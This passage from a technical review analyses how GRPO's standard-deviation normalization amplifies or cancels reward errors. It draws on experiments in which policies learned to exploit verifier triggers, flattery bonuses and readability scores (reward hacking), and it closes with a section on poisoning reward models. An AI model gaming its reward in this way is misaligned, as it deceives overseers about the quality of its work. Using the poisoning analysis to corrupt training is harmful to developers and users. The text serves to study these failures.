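and the standardized advantages are √((G − k)/k) for each response that passes and −√(k/(G − k)) for each that fails. Bay and Yearick add these up to get the update from the whole group. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y) over the responses that pass, and s₋ the average over those that fail. The passing responses contribute

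(1/G) · k · √((G − k)/k) · s₊ = σ s₊

and the same calculation gives −σ s₋ for the failing ones. The update is therefore

σ (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. The difference in brackets sets the direction, towards the responses that passed and away from those that failed, and σ sets the size. In mean-only GRPO the size is σ² instead. Leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the result is exact for a group of any size. For a group of eight it gives:

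| Responses that pass | Standardized GRPO | Relative to an even split | Mean-only GRPO | Relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 66% | 0.11 | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 87% | 0.19 | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 97% | 0.23 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.25 | 100% |

A group whose rewards are all the same adds nothing to the training signal. Most groups from very easy and very hard prompts are like this, which limits the extra weight these prompts get from dividing by the standard deviation. With large groups, the division raises their share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. This smaller rise still helped the hardest quarter of the prompts, which reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it.

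The difference was harder to see in a real language model. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Two Dr. GRPO runs finished 0.3 and 1.8 points above the standard run, gaps about as large as the one between two seeds of the same method.

### One false positive among eight wrong answers

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier passes, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it fails. GRPO uses only the verdicts, so it can't distinguish a false positive from a real success. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier passes one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Correct verdicts would have given all eight an advantage of zero. In mean-only GRPO, the false positive gets 0.875, the same as a single right answer would, and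 the others get −0.125. If all eight answers are right and the verifier fails one, standard GRPO gives that answer −2.65.

Random errors cause such mistakes often. If each verdict flips independently with probability 0.1, a unanimous group of eight stays unanimous only if no verdict flips or all of them do. The probability of that is

0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.43

In the other 57% of unanimous groups, errors create a false difference between rewards, usually through a single flip. This share is 34% for groups of four and 81% for groups of sixteen. It would be lower if errors tended to occur together within a group, which *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* found they do for rule-based checkers.

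Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded solve rates on a large set of mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. If 10% of verdicts were flipped, about a quarter of all groups would train the policy on reward differences caused entirely by error.

The proportion can be much worse for a weak policy. Before training and without worked examples in the prompt, Hou's model solved 0.08% of the problems. At that rate, only 0.6% of groups of eight would contain a right answer, while flipping 10% of rewards would create a false contrast in about 57% of groups. Hou avoided this by adding three worked examples, which raised the success rate to 18.3%.

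### Why random errors average out and directed errors add up

Randomly flipped verdicts in a unanimous group don't push the policy in any consistent direction, because every response is equally likely to benefit. If one of eight wrong answers is marked right at random, each response has a one-in-eight chance of an advantage of 2.65 and otherwise gets −0.38, so its expected advantage is zero. This holds for any number of flips, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

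Flipped rewards add a lot of variance in unanimous groups, where the true rewards are all the same. In standardized GRPO, the squared advantages average 1 in every group whose rewards differ, whether the difference is real or caused by flips. With 10% of rewards flipped, a unanimous group therefore has an expected mean squared advantage of 0.57, which is 57% of the value for an evenly split group. In mean-only GRPO, the unanimous group's value is 0.079, which is 32% of the evenly split group's 0.25. So dividing by the standard deviation amplifies this noise relative to an evenly split group, but by less than a factor of two.

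Directed errors affect advantages differently from random errors, even when both are equally frequent. Suppose that four of eight wrong answers open with a certain phrase, and that the verifier passes each of these with probability 0.1 and never passes the others. This produces 0.4 false positives per group on average, the same as random errors that pass each of the eight with probability 0.05. Responses with the phrase get an average advantage of zero under the random errors, but 0.14 under the directed errors, while the other responses get −0.14.

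If the policy stayed the same, the responses with the phrase would accumulate a total advantage of about 14 over 100 such groups, while random errors would typically add up to about 2, positive or negative. Over 10,000 groups, the totals would be about 1,400 and 22. The total for the phrase grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the typical total from random errors grows only with the square root of that number.

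A model can still learn when its advantages average to zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this came from a bias in clipping, from benchmark problems the model had already seen, or from the strength of the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

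### How much signal survives random errors

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, calculate how much of the clean signal remains on average. Let FPR be the probability that the verifier passes a wrong answer and FNR the probability that it fails a right one. A right answer then has an expected reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one has FPR. The difference between them is

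J = 1 − FPR − FNR

where it would be 1 without errors. In mean-only GRPO, the expected gradient is therefore J times the clean one. Standardized GRPO adds a second factor, the clean spread divided by the corrupted spread. The next table gives the result when both error rates are 10%.

| Policy's success rate | Clean spread | Corrupted spread | Signal left, mean-only | Signal left, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
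| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.35 | 80% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 80% | 26% |

On hard prompts, false positives widen the spread of rewards, and dividing by a wider spread shrinks the advantages. Standardized GRPO therefore gives rare successes much less extra weight than it otherwise would.

These figures use the spread of rewards over all the responses the policy might give, while GRPO uses the spread within the sampled group. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two differ systematically on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, the full distribution would give a right answer an advantage of 4.36, but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

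El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction. They estimate the two error rates on labelled examples and replace each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, whose expected value is the clean reward. This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so standardization would cancel it. They instead divide by an estimate of the spread of the clean rewards, or don't divide at all.

Without the division, the correction raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. This 6.7-point gain was the largest with a real reward model. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems, one policy improved by 1.5 points, from 9.0% to 10.5%, and the other by 0.1 points.

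I doubt these gains come from removing noise. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for the whole training set. In mean-only GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels the FPR term, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath and 4.2 for the reward model used on code. This increases the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty without changing which responses training favours. Weakening the penalty should have much the same effect.

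With artificial error rates of 10% and 20%, El Mansouri and colleagues' corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on clean rewards reached 65.7%. Removing noise shouldn't make a model better than one trained without noise, and they suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularization.

The results with standardized GRPO are also uncertain. In one variant, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards, then divided by the spread of the corrected rewards. This should give the same advantages as no correction, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. These differences are probably due to chance, though setting aside a fifth of the problems to estimate the error rates may have contributed. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points. Both gains are smaller than the 3.7-point drop, so they could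 also be due to chance.

### When random errors make training collapse

The sign of J matters more than its size. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) writes J as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is the same quantity because the true-positive rate is 1 − FNR. The paper models a policy that chooses among right and wrong ways of answering. Under standardized GRPO, the probability of a wrong answer in this model falls if J is positive, rises if J is negative, and has no tendency in either direction if J is zero.

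The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, about 10,000 Python problems, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. The table shows average accuracy on separate problems over five runs per setting. Before this training, the model scored 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
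| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, the policy improved when J was positive and collapsed when J was negative. The runs were too short to show the title's claim that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, meaning that a policy with a positive J eventually becomes as accurate as one trained on clean rewards. With a KL penalty, this isn't true even in theory, since Rad et al. and El Mansouri et al. both find that a lower J makes training settle at a lower accuracy. In practice, a model can also collapse when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama-3.1-8B model that did so with 30% of its rewards flipped, which corresponds to a J of 0.4.

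J also doesn't explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives, even though J was 0.3 in both cases. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster convergence without false negatives, which is the opposite of the result.

A simpler explanation is that false negatives can leave many groups unanimous, and every answer in a unanimous group gets zero advantage. Take a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time. With 70% false negatives, 73% of groups of eight contain no passes, and every pass goes to a right answer. With 70% false positives, only 9% of groups are unanimous, but just 17% of passes go to right answers, so the advantages are noisy. In standardized GRPO, the average push towards right answers is about a fifth weaker with these false positives than with the false negatives, and the mean squared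 advantage is 3.4 times as large.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same asymmetry at much lower error rates. Averaged over three seeds and six benchmarks, a GRPO-trained model scored 48.4% with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

### Does standardization cancel random flips?

Hou argues that standardized GRPO removes the main effect of random flips exactly. If verdicts flip with probability ε, a response with clean reward r has the expected reward

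(1 − 2ε)r + ε

This is an affine transformation, so it only rescales the clean reward and adds a constant. Standardization cancels both changes, so only the extra variance remains, according to Hou.

In Hou's experiments, the flips did cost little. The runs lasted 80 steps, and accuracy started at 18.3%.

| Training reward | Test accuracy | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 44.4% | 100% |
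| 10% of verdicts flipped | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Pass for correct format only | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

With 30% flips, the retained share was 61% and 83% in a comparison on a different set of problems. The same flips did far more damage when Hou used the verifier to pick the best of 32 answers, which involves no averaging. Selection kept 57% of its possible gain with 10% flips and 14% with 30%.

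But the argument holds only for expected rewards, and GRPO standardizes the rewards that the verifier actually gives. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier flips each reward with 10% probability. Every expected reward is then 0.1, and standardizing these would give eight zeros. The actual rewards differ in 57% of such groups, which makes the advantages nonzero. Plesner and colleagues point out more generally that normalization is nonlinear, so equal expected rewards don't imply equal expected advantages.

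Averaging over all possible flips in a group of eight shows how much of a right answer's advantage survives at a flip rate of 10%:

| Right answers in the group | Hou's argument | Mean-only GRPO | Standardized GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Dividing by the standard deviation restores almost none of the signal lost to corrupted rewards in the evenly split group, and it increases that loss in the group with one right answer. A false positive in the second group widens the spread of rewards and reduces the right answer's advantage.

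Hou adds that the optimizer, Adam, also cancels changes of scale. Adam can offset a reduction that is the same in every group, including in mean-only GRPO. However, the reduction in standardized GRPO varies between groups, and Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, including its noise.

The small loss of accuracy at 10% flips doesn't support the argument, because a policy can lose a fifth of its signal and still learn nearly as much in 80 steps if progress is already slowing down. The shares in the first table are also imprecise, because only one run had correct verdicts.

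### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The format-only reward in Hou's experiment did much more harm than random flips because the policy could learn to earn it. By the end, 97% of responses had the right format, while accuracy had risen only slightly. Egashira and colleagues studied such systematic errors directly and showed where the theory of random errors stops applying.

In the experiments where the verifier passed every response containing a certain keyword, it never rejected a correct answer. The true-positive rate was always 100%, so J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, could not fall below zero. According to the theory, accuracy should never have declined, but it fell to 0.6% when the keyword was "python".

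For example, suppose a policy writes half its answers in plain prose, and 60% of those are right. It writes the other half in a code-like style, and those are always wrong but always pass. The false-positive rate is 71%, so J is 0.29 and the theory predicts learning. But the plain answers get an average reward of 0.6, while the code-like answers get 1. The policy can raise its reward by switching to the code-like style, and accuracy then falls towards zero. The prediction fails because the theory assumes every wrong answer has the same chance of passing.

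Egashira and colleagues' measure of this conflict is the *conditional advantage*, the average clean advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the rest of their group. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers, and the outcome depended on both the conditional advantage and how common the phrase was before training:

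- Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made accuracy collapse.
- Common phrases with a positive one usually made it level off too early.
- Rare phrases with a positive one could spread along with the right answers and have the same effect.
- Rare phrases with a negative one tended to disappear before they did any harm.

A trigger also has to yield a high enough average reward for the policy to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In the example above, such a trigger would give the code style an average reward of 0.5, less than the plain style's 0.6.

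The overall error rate predicted training outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted approximate sums and halved its accepted range by keeping only one side of the correct sum. The narrower verifier made fewer errors at the start of training, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that the one-sided errors taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

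Similar failures occur with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge that accepted generic opening phrases. In the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Persistent errors can also be fairly harmless if the policy doesn't learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives caused by gaps in an existing set of unit tests, which are the same every time training returns to a problem. In Gupta and Joshi's results for leaky tests on the MBPP programming problems, the gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps.

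## When does cancellation dominate, and when does amplification?

Dividing by the spread of rewards in a group changes only the group's weight relative to other groups in the batch, leaving the ratio of corrupted to clean signal within the group unchanged. Cancellation dominates when responses in a group share nearly all of the error, or when clean rewards differ far more than corrupted ones do. Amplification dominates when the batch contains many groups with nearly tied rewards and the error in those groups varies from response to response.

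### One multiplier for the whole group

The standardized advantage is

A_i = g · [(f_i − f̄) + δ(b_i − b̄)], where g = 1/(σ + ε)

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) call g a scaling coefficient shared by all responses in the group and note that it preserves the relative weights of a reward's components.

*MO-GRPO* proves that in a large group whose reward is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, the correlation between each part and the advantage is that part's standard deviation divided by the total reward's standard deviation. The advantages therefore follow the more variable part more closely. Within a group, the correlation is the same for mean-only GRPO, because skipping the division by the group's standard deviation only rescales the advantages.

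Suppose the rewards for two prompts each contain corruption with a spread of 0.005, uncorrelated with the clean rewards. The responses to prompt A differ a lot in quality, and those to prompt B hardly differ.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean spread | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Corruption spread | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Total spread | 0.500 | 0.0051 |
| Multiplier g | 2 | 196 |
| Clean part after the division | 1.00 | 0.20 |
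| Corrupted part after the division | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Corruption is one hundredth the size of the clean signal on prompt A and five times its size on prompt B, with or without division by the standard deviation. But its share of the two prompts' combined total rises from 2% under mean-only GRPO (0.010 of 0.511) to 45% under standardized GRPO (0.99 of 2.19). The whole increase comes from prompt B, whose weight relative to prompt A grows 98-fold.

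Adding variances instead of standard deviations gives corrupted shares of 0.02% and 48%. Measured this way, the batch's corrupted share is a weighted average of the groups' corrupted shares. Mean-only GRPO weights each group by the variance of its rewards, while standardized GRPO gives equal weight to every group whose rewards aren't all the same.

The division's effect therefore depends on how many prompts are near-tied. The next table adds component sizes as before for batches that mix prompts like A with prompts like B.

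| Prompts like B | Corrupted share, mean-only | Corrupted share, standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 45% |
| 90% | 8.9% | 76% |
| 100% | 83% | 83% |

When only one prompt in a hundred is near-tied, dividing by the standard deviation has little effect. The effect is largest when near-tied and well-separated groups are both common. If every prompt is near-tied like B, the corrupted share is the same with or without the division, because there are no cleaner groups for the near-tied ones to outweigh.

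These figures measure size but not direction. A consistent bonus for flattery pushes the policy the same way in every group, while clean signals from unrelated prompts often push it in different directions. Consistent corruption that makes up 10% of the total can therefore have more than 10% of the effect, and random corruption that makes up the same share can have less.

### What the optimizer removes

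The average size of the advantages matters less than these relative weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each parameter's update by a running root-mean-square of its recent gradients. This cancels any change of scale that all gradients share, as Hou points out, but not a 98-fold change in one prompt's weight relative to another.

Overall scale still matters against the KL penalty, whose weight is fixed. It can also matter late in training for mean-only GRPO, which protects against small errors only while other groups supply large clean differences. If almost every group becomes and stays near-tied, the gradients shrink, and Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks after them. With a common setting, that average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Over that period, Adam would scale the updates back up, undoing much of the reduction from mean-only GRPO, and most of the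 restored signal would be corruption. The experiments on near-tied groups didn't test this, but it follows from how Adam works.

### Two rewards for one translation

*MO-GRPO* tests what the division does when one part of the reward dominates within the group. It trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability scores varied more within groups, so they mostly determined the advantages. A policy can raise its readability score without translating well. One Llama model trained with standardized GRPO scored 0.99 for readability on a passage by answering in English.

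Readability stands in for the corrupted feature here. The table shows how much training changed each score and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

| Model | Division by spread | Change in accuracy | Change in readability | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | Yes | −0.04 | +0.16 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | No (Dr. GRPO) | +0.01 | +0.03 | 68.4% |
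| Qwen | Yes | −0.02 | +0.08 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | No (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.6% |
| Llama | Yes | −0.05 | +0.23 | 35.6% |
| Llama | No (Dr. GRPO) | −0.02 | +0.10 | 42.6% |

Training without the division lost less accuracy in all three cases. The Llama model still traded accuracy for readability, as one would expect if readability makes up the same proportion of each group's signal with or without the division. In two other runs on translation into Chinese, without the division, the preference rate rose from 53.9% to 62.4% for Qwen but fell from 33.2% to 28.3% for Llama.

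The improvement must come from the weights between groups or from some other difference between the methods, because it can't come from a better mixture within groups. The KL penalty is a plausible explanation. Both scores normally lie between 0 and 1, so dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages and weakens the penalty by comparison. With Dr. GRPO, Qwen's two scores ended where they had started, which suggests that the policy moved less.

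### The conditions side by side

The table applies to one group. The clean spread is the standard deviation of its clean rewards, and δσ_b is the spread of the corruption.

| Error in the group | What is left after subtracting the mean | What the division adds |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every response | Clean differences only | No corruption; cancellation is complete |
| δσ_b far below the clean spread | Mostly clean differences | Little, because clean differences set the spread |
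| δσ_b near the clean spread | Clean and corrupted parts of similar size | Full weight for a mixed signal |
| δσ_b far above the clean spread | Almost only corruption | Full weight for the error, however small |
| Aligned with clean quality | Clean differences, stretched | A smaller multiplier, which offsets the stretching |
| Opposed to clean quality | Clean differences, shrunk or reversed | A larger multiplier, which enlarges what is left |
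| Total spread far below ε | A trace | Almost nothing; advantages stay near zero |

When a reward counts votes, corruption from sampling noise can easily match the clean spread. Suppose a recommender's reward is the fraction of 40 people who named a title, and 5% of all possible respondents would name it. The measured fraction then has a standard error of 0.034, which is more than the 0.025 that one extra person adds. If the lists in a group differ by only one vote, which one scores higher depends largely on who happened to reply, yet dividing by the group's standard deviation still gives the higher-scoring list a full-sized advantage.

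Near ties can make training fail but don't always do so, as the results for this reward in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* show. With the division, a Llama model diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. A Qwen model trained normally with the same reward and division once the developers also controlled the length of its lists, and it did better with the division than with a batch-wide scale.

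### Errors that agree or disagree with quality

When corruption is correlated with clean quality, the group's variance contains a third term:

σ² = σ_f² + δ²σ_b² + 2δ · Cov(f, b)

where σ_f is the clean spread. Hu and colleagues draw the consequence for rewards with several parts. Parts that rise together widen the total spread and reduce the multiplier, while parts that pull against each other narrow the spread and increase it.

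In the simplest case, half of a group's responses are plain and deserve a reward of 0.80, and the other half flatter the user and deserve 0.70. The reward model adds a bonus for flattery or subtracts a penalty for it.

| Error for flattery | Reward, plain | Reward, flattering | Plain advantage, mean-only | Plain advantage, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 1 |
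| +0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 1 |
| +0.09 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.005 | 1 |
| +0.11 | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.005 | −1 |

As in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the order of the rewards. A bonus smaller than the quality gap of 0.10 therefore has no effect on the advantages, but even a slightly larger one fully reverses them.

Below the threshold, normalization cancels the corruption exactly only because the group contains just two distinct rewards. With three or more, a bonus that opposes the true reward also changes the relative distances between responses, and multiplying all the rewards by the same factor can't restore them.

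### Errors below the stabilizer

The stabilizer ε suppresses corruption only if the clean rewards are also tied to within about ε. Otherwise, the differences between clean rewards keep the spread well above ε.

It also matters where the software adds the constant ε. The usual formula adds it to the standard deviation, but *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) adds it to the variance, inside the square root. With ε = 0.000001, the minimum denominator is then 0.001 instead of 0.000001. If one of eight tied responses gets a stray bonus of 0.0001, it keeps 97% of the advantage it would have without ε when ε is outside the root, and 3% when ε is inside.

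### Very large errors

If one response's reward has an error much larger than the spread of the clean rewards, the group size still limits how large that response's advantage can get. But the error also inflates the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the other responses' advantages.

If the worst response in the earlier example, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, gets a stray bonus of 10, the mean becomes 3.0 and the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 4.16. The standardized advantages are then 1.73, −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53, so the three accurately scored responses are all discouraged almost equally. The difference in advantage between the best and worst of these three shrinks from 1.79 to 0.10.

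Li, Tian and colleagues measured this on rewards saved from an earlier training run, in which a reward model scored a 4-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems. They took 5,000 groups of 16 responses, changed one reward at a time, and recomputed the advantages. The table shows the median results for the two largest shifts they report in detail, with each shift measured in standard deviations of all the saved rewards.

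| Shift in one reward | Increase in group spread | Contrast kept among the other responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 6.9 times | 14.5% |
| 16 standard deviations | 27.4 times | 3.6% |

Both shifts are more extreme than they sound because they are measured in standard deviations of the whole stream. One such standard deviation was 1.165 points, but the median spread within a group was only 0.165 points, so the smaller shift was 28 times the typical group spread and the larger one 113 times. By the same formula, shifting an average response by four times its own group's spread would leave about 72% of the contrast.

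The measurements closely match the formula's predictions for groups of 16, which confirms the arithmetic on realistic rewards. The test didn't measure how often a reward model makes errors this large. It also didn't retrain any model, so it can't show how much the lost contrast harms training. The paper also proposes a robust estimator that keeps 52% of the contrast under the largest shift.

Mean-only GRPO keeps the differences between uncorrupted rewards at their original size, but a large error in one group can reduce the influence of the others. Suppose 32 groups have equal spreads until one reward error makes one group's spread 27.4 times as large. That group then supplies 47% of the batch's total signal by size, compared with 3% under standardized GRPO. Adam also scales the whole update down as its running average of squared gradients rises, so the other 31 groups lose influence. Dividing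 by each group's spread confines the harm from a very large error to a single group, although the division itself does the harm when errors are small.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models with a deliberately extreme reward. The models had to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. One exact refusal phrase earned 5 points, and any other response lost 1. A much larger model judged that 48% to 53% of outputs exploited the reward after training with GRPO, compared with 67% to 68% after RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

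Yao and colleagues credit GRPO's normalization with diluting the extreme reward. In a group of eight with rewards of 5 and −1, the standard deviation is about 2 to 3, so dividing by it shrinks the advantages. But the gap between the two rewards is the same on every prompt, and Adam removes most of the effect of shrinking every group's advantages together. DAPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, had a rate of 67.2% with the smallest model, about the same as RLOO, and fell to 45.5% only with an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO's reward also rose most slowly in the smallest model, so GRPO may have moved less far in the same direction.

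### How a bonus becomes a shared offset

The boundary between response-specific and shared corruption moves during training, because training changes how many responses carry the feature. Let q be the share of the policy's responses that do. In a large group, the standard deviation of b is

σ_b = √(q(1 − q))

which is zero when no response has the feature, largest when half of them do, and zero again when all of them do. At that last point every response gets δ, so the bonus has become part of the shared offset c and subtracting the mean removes it.

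The next table shows the effect of a 0.01 bonus in groups of eight whose clean rewards are tied. The push is how much an update raises the feature's log-odds on average, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Responses with the feature | Groups containing both kinds | Push, mean-only | Push, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.00009 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.0008 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.0022 | 0.46 |
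| 90% | 57% | 0.0008 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.00009 | 0.026 |

Both methods push the feature in the same direction at every stage and stop at the same place. The division makes the push 200 to 300 times as strong, which can determine whether the policy adopts the feature within a realistic number of steps.

A bonus that every response with the feature receives acts like a perfect verifier for that feature. The equation that Rad and colleagues derive for standardized GRPO with a perfect verifier therefore applies to it:

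dq/dt = η · [q(1 − q)]^(3/2)

where η is the learning rate. Solving this for large groups shows how slowly the process finishes. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes slightly longer than the whole climb from 1% to 99%. In practice, a corrupted feature is likely to stay just short of universal, with an occasional group that still rewards it.

The bonus also has no effect if the policy never produces the rewarded feature, because it creates no difference between responses, so training can't introduce the feature. If the feature is rare, the bonus's effect depends on chance. When 1% of responses have the feature, only about one in thirteen groups of eight contains responses both with and without it.

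The experiments in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* suggest that the timing of the bonus matters more than its size. In one run, the bonus coefficient fell gradually from 0.1 and had reached about 0.068 when the agent's performance began to decline, but the agent still collapsed. The only schedule that avoided collapse removed the bonus entirely during the early period, while performance was still improving.

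One warning rule checks whether a signal keeps varying within groups while it dominates the groups' reward spread. In a held-out set of runs, the rule detected all three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs.

Once a feature has saturated, other differences in reward determine the spread. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for flattery and 0.001 for bullet points, and half of the responses have each feature, independently. While flattery still varies, it supplies nearly all of the spread, and the bullet points contribute about 0.1 to a typical standardized advantage. When every response flatters, the bullet points supply all of the spread and contribute 1, so normalization now amplifies this smaller error ten times as much. Under mean-only GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the bullet points contribute 0.0005 in both cases.

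### Why cancellation doesn't reverse the change

When every response in a group has the feature, the bonus contributes zero to every advantage. It therefore stops reinforcing the feature, but the earlier reinforcement is not reversed. If the feature also lowers the clean reward, that loss is the same for every response, so subtracting the mean removes it from the advantages too.

The KL penalty can pull the policy back toward the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses a standard result for the policy that training with this penalty converges to. If two responses earn the same reward, the odds between them return to those of the reference model. If one earns δ more, the odds in its favor are exp(δ/β) times those of the reference model, where β is the weight of the penalty.

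Under mean-only GRPO, which doesn't divide rewards by their spread, a bonus of 0.01 and a β of 0.04 make that factor 1.28, so a feature that started in 10% of responses would settle at about 12%. With the division and tied groups of eight, the same penalty would balance the push toward the feature only after the odds had risen by a factor of at least 10²⁰, so the policy would adopt the feature almost completely despite the penalty.

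Other prompts can also reverse the change, because the policy uses the same parameters for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen studied this in a model small enough to compute every response's probability exactly. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, and used the exact mean reward as the baseline without dividing by the spread.

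Before training, 12.8% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems, where that answer was rejected, lowered its probability. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% after training. The ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so this average is weak evidence of an increase, but with a higher learning rate the share clearly rose in all ten runs. When each problem had separate parameters, it made no difference whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

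In a simplified theory, training makes a wrong answer more likely if the share of its probability that lies on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the policy may first learn an exploit and later lose it. If the reward model gives a bonus for some feature on every prompt, training does not correct this unless, on some prompts, the feature lowers the clean reward by more than the bonus adds.

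Without a correction of this kind, errors that the verifier accepts can reinforce themselves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that these errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a larger share tends to grow faster. The growth stops when the verifier accepts every response. In the paper's language model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

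Repairing the damage also has a proven limit. Two different accounts of which accepted responses are correct can fit the same verdicts, and training then produces identical records under both. No method that uses only those records can be guaranteed to reduce the errors without also reducing correct responses. The missing information has to come from outside the reward, such as from a person who checks some accepted responses.

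## What does this mean for someone who poisons rewards on purpose?

An attacker who corrupts a reward source gains nothing by raising every score for a prompt equally, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The corruption has to make some responses to a prompt score higher than others. Standardized GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so when the uncorrupted scores are nearly tied, the size of that difference hardly matters, and limiting how far any score can move gives little protection. Attackers have planted unwanted behaviour in GRPO-trained models through shared responses and training prompts, but no experiment seems to have tested how dividing by the standard deviation affects an attack on a reward model.

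### Why limits on score changes protect little

A developer might accept a new reward model only if its scores stay within some limit of a trusted model's scores. This check is useful only if the limit is small compared with the spread of scores within a group, which can be much narrower than the overall spread. In the reward-model scores that Li, Tian and colleagues saved, a tenth of the overall standard deviation is 71% of the median group spread. In a group of 16 with that median spread, raising the score of one response from the group mean by this amount would raise its advantage from 0 to 0.65. The same shift would raise the advantage more in the half of the groups with a narrower spread.

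A tiny bonus can also matter when only some of the clean rewards are tied. *GradAlign* (2026) proves, using a policy with three possible responses, that the division can change the direction of the average update when rewards take more than two values. For example, suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, one good (reward 1) and two bad (reward 0), and training uses groups of two. An attacker adds 0.01 to the reward for one of the bad responses. The table shows each response's average advantage.

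| Response | Mean-only, clean | Mean-only, poisoned | Standardized, clean | Standardized, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.333 | 0.332 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bad, with bonus | −0.167 | −0.163 | −0.33 | 0 |
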